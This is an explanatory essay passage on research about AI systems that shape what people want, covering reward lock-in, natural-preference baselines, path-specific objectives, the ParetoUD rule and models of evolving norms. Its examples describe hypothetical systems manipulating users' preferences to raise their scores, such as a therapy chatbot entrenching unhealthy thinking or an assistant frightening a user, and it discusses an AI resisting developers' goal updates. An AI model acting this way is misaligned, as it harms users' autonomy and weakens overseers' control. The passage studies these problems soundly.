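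Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In one of their examples, a robot and a human player work together in a cooking game, putting onions into pots and delivering the finished soups. The player cares about the team's score and about doing a favourite job, and she comes to like whichever job she does. Suppose she starts out liking only deliveries, but while crossing the kitchen she is about to drop an onion into a pot, which would help the team. A robot that goes by her initial preferences has a reason to block her, since she might discover that she enjoys handling onions. If the robot goes by her current preferences instead, it has a reason to push her towards onions. Each soup takes three onions and only one delivery, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy, and the robot gains by keeping the plates from her until she gives in and handles onions.

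The second example is closer to real products. A company learns the preferences of a user of its therapy chatbot, then trains the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many conversations. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him about his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the chatbot has kept them from changing, he will give the same answers.

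Fixing the initial preferences can also push a person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it.

Suppose the ambition has a strength of 6 and the later aversion a strength of 10. By Derek's initial preferences, leaving him alone frustrates a desire of strength 6 at every step and making him a poet frustrates none, so the assistant should get him writing and keep him at it. By the preferences he then has, he is worse off by 10 at every step. The assistant changes his preferences only as a side effect of giving him the life he initially wanted. Carroll and colleagues note that the aversion could be as strong as we like without affecting the result.

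Most of the other rules handle Derek no better. Left alone, he would go on dreaming of poetry, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones and give the same answer. A privileged rule that favours the ambitious Derek also gives that answer. The best plan by his final preferences is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the years he disliked. Judging by current preferences gets this case right, since 6 is less than 10. But a frustration-minimizing assistant would delete the ambition instead if it could.

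### Preferences that would have changed anyway

The natural-preference rule is meant to fix the lock-in. People change even without machines, so the standard should change with them. If, without the machine, Clara would have tired of medicine and taken up teaching, the machine should help her teach from the time she would have switched.

Applying the rule requires estimating what a person would have wanted in circumstances that didn't occur. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have based this estimate on a user who could take in all existing content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Since no such user exists, they used random recommendations in their 2022 simulations, which at least don't steer a user's tastes in any particular direction.

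A company could estimate how preferences would change under random recommendations without giving real users random feeds for months. In the study, the researchers trained a model on records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people had picked. The model estimates a user's preferences at the next step, and an assumed rule turns those preferences into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. The researchers then ran the model forward with random recommendations, adding each simulated choice to the user's history before predicting the next.

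This worked fairly well on simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up. The estimated total score was about 40 per cent too high for the system that maximized engagement and about 7 per cent too low for the one with a penalty for shifting preferences, but the estimates still put the two in the right order. A company can't look up the true preferences of real users, so it could check only whether the model predicted their choices, and it would have to trust the assumed link between what people choose and what they want.

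Calling the baseline "natural" is also somewhat misleading, because a random feed influences people too. In one of their 2024 examples, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive option, but admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The baseline also includes the effects that poverty and habit would have had on a person's preferences. If Jayamma would have stopped wanting equal pay after ten years at the kiln, a machine that follows her natural preferences would have no incentive to get it for her after that.

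The rule also discourages good influence. Judged by Diana's natural preferences, every nudge from the AI trainer is a nuisance, even though she would soon be glad of it. The same is true of teaching or therapy that pupils or patients would never have come to value on their own. The 2022 study acknowledges that a list of trusted changes will never be complete, so a system built on one will also penalize harmless changes.

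### Cutting the path through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for building such objectives. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. People's preferences and political beliefs are typical examples. They try to ensure that the machine gains nothing by controlling people's preferences, rather than specify which preferences are good, a task they describe as unenviable.

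The method starts from a diagram whose arrows show what causes what. The machine's action affects both Clara's career and her preferences, and both affect the score. The machine has an incentive to control her preferences only if some chain of arrows runs from its action through her preferences to the score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows that lead from the action to the preferences. To evaluate sending Clara to medical school, the designer works out what would happen to her career if she went, but scores that career by the preferences she would have had if the machine had taken some default action. The researchers prove that a machine trained on this score has no incentive to use her preferences as a means to a higher score.

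The proof doesn't cover side effects. A machine might recommend evening shifts to Clara because they pay well, and the shifts might leave her too tired to care about medicine, even though the machine gains nothing from her loss of interest. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need to assume that preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to change them for the worse. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable in this sense, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are.

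The objective is also hard to implement because, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't reveal the quantity the machine is supposed to maximize. No trial could send Clara to medical school while her preferences developed as though she had stayed at the office. The designer has to calculate the result from a causal model of her, so any mistake in the model carries over into the objective.

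*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a similar device to stop an AI system from resisting its developers' attempts to update its goal. The system can reject any update without penalty. Its new goal rewards it as though it had rejected the update, even when it hasn't, and adds a small bonus for accepting, so it gains nothing by resisting. The paper deals only with the goals of machines, but the bonus suggests a way to break the tie in Clara's table. A small penalty for altering her would make deletion slightly worse than doing nothing. The designer would need some way to measure the alteration, which the cut diagram was supposed to make unnecessary.

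### Forbidding influence

A designer worried about side effects could forbid influence. The machine then serves Clara's current preferences as well as it can, but may use only plans under which her preferences develop as they would have without it. This rules out deletion and very probably medical school, because four years of anatomy and night shifts would change what she wants. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the best plan this rule allows is to do nothing.

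Having the machine look only one step ahead seems a gentler way to get the same protection. If each step's score uses the preferences Clara had just before the machine acted, deleting a preference can raise the score only in later steps, which the machine ignores. But if the score comes after the action, as when a user rates a chatbot's answer, deleting a preference raises it immediately.

But a machine with such a short horizon would never get Clara into medicine, because the fees and examinations come years before the benefit. It can also do harm that a machine with a longer horizon would avoid. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but makes people distrust the site later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will keep showing it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

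### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows some influence on preferences. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among such plans, the machine picks one that can't be made better according to one set without being made worse according to another. They call this rule ParetoUD, after Pareto efficiency in economics.

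The rule works well if medical school is available and no reachable version of Clara minds it. The Clara who wants medicine prefers medical school to nothing, and the Clara who has lost interest doesn't care either way, so the rule excludes deletion. A Clara who wanted nothing would have no influence on the result, whereas under the final-preference rule she would approve of everything the machine had done to her.

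A problem arises if some experience could make Clara hate hospitals. That version of her would be averse to being a medical student, so by her standards medical school is worse than inaction, and the rule forbids it. This holds even if the machine has no plan to produce that Clara and she is very unlikely to appear. The rule forbids any action that is worse than inaction by the standards of any version the machine could bring about. A more persuasive machine can bring about more versions of people, so the rule allows it to do less for them.

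This is why the rule permits only inaction for both Bob and Diana. Bob as he naturally is rejects the conspiracy theories, and the tired Diana rejects the nudges. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if none of a system's possible actions pass the test, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. That advice is sensible for Bob's recommender but harder to accept for a trainer whose purpose is to get tired people moving.

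Even this rule allows some doubtful influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. Every version of him agrees that two units are better than one, so the plan passes. But by the standards he has at the time, his reward falls from −1 to −5 a day, mostly because he now worries about water. No version objects to the worry, because each compares only amounts of water, and its own anxiety is the same in both cases. They mark this result as hard to assess. It comes from the same gap that leaves out H, as no version can object to becoming another.

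### Limits on how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, their 2026 workshop paper, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran take it for granted that AI systems will change what people want, and look for limits on how. They think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often to be useful. In their framework the system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but may use only plans that satisfy five conditions:

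- **Coherence:** the plan doesn't create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- **Endorsement:** at the end of the period, she doesn't regret too much of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where a chosen baseline would have taken them.
- **Accuracy:** the system doesn't add to the factual errors that her preferences depend on.
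- **Empowerment:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

Deleting Clara's ambition could easily pass the first two. A person with fewer wants has fewer conflicts between them, and without the ambition, Clara would have little to regret. The accuracy condition would stop a chatbot from inventing stories about miserable doctors, but not from telling her many true ones. Empowerment would protect her chance of applying again, but only while the system was unsure what she wanted.

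Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence. At each step, the designer measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under the baseline. Each distance must stay below one limit, and their sum over all steps must stay within another.

This condition is stricter than it looks because it sums the system's influence over time. If the system permanently weakens Clara's ambition by 1, it uses 1 unit of the budget at every later step, so over a long enough period a fixed budget rules out even a slight permanent change. It rules out a lasting love of jazz for the same reason. The condition is also too loose in one respect, because it compares averages. A system equally likely to raise or lower Clara's ambition by 3 would show no influence.

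Much depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. The tutor baseline would let software change pupils about as much as a good teacher does, which the natural-preference rule would not allow. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination, but they don't say which changes would count as improvements in those cases. They also leave the limits, the budget and the measure of distance open. They describe the paper, which reports no experiments, as a sketch of the problem.

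### Keeping up with changing norms

Kanwal and Tran mainly consider one person and one system. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask what happens when everybody has a personal assistant that has learned their values, and society then changes. They worry about lock-in, with millions of assistants each holding a user to what she used to care about.

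In their model, a person's values are a point in space. Her surroundings pull that point towards the values that would serve her best in current conditions, and her assistant pulls it towards its own picture of her, which is always slightly out of date. Let α be the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which it updates its picture, and *w* the speed at which she learns from her surroundings. If the best values move steadily at speed *v*, and we ignore friends and random changes, she ends up trailing behind them by

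*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*).

With the default settings of the simulations (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05 and *v* 0.002), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.5 triples the lag to 0.24. If the assistant also updates five times as fast, the lag returns to 0.08. So in this model an assistant can pull strongly on people without holding them back much, as long as it updates quickly when they change.

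Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, and with sudden shocks as well as slow drift. After an extreme shock, users whose assistants pulled weakly on them recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly still hadn't recovered when the simulation ended. These users kept relying on their assistants because each assistant still matched its user, even though neither matched the world. The researchers propose an assistant that weakens its pull when the user no longer matches her surroundings. In their simulation, the assistant also had to update its picture of the user faster, because otherwise it later drew her back towards the old picture.

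All this evidence comes from equations and simulated people. A real assistant would also need to know how far a user's values were from the best ones for her circumstances, and the researchers accept that it would have to infer this from indirect signs.

The model also assumes that the surroundings are changing for the better. A person scores highest when her values match her surroundings, so if the norm at the kiln is that women earn less, Jayamma's score rises as she comes to accept it. An assistant that loosened its pull would then be helping her adapt in the way that worried Elster and Sen. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish a healthy change of norms from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights, and that holding on to older values might protect people when the change is harmful. If Jayamma had wanted equal pay when she started work, an assistant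 that was slow to forget this might serve her better than one that quickly adjusted to her new preferences.
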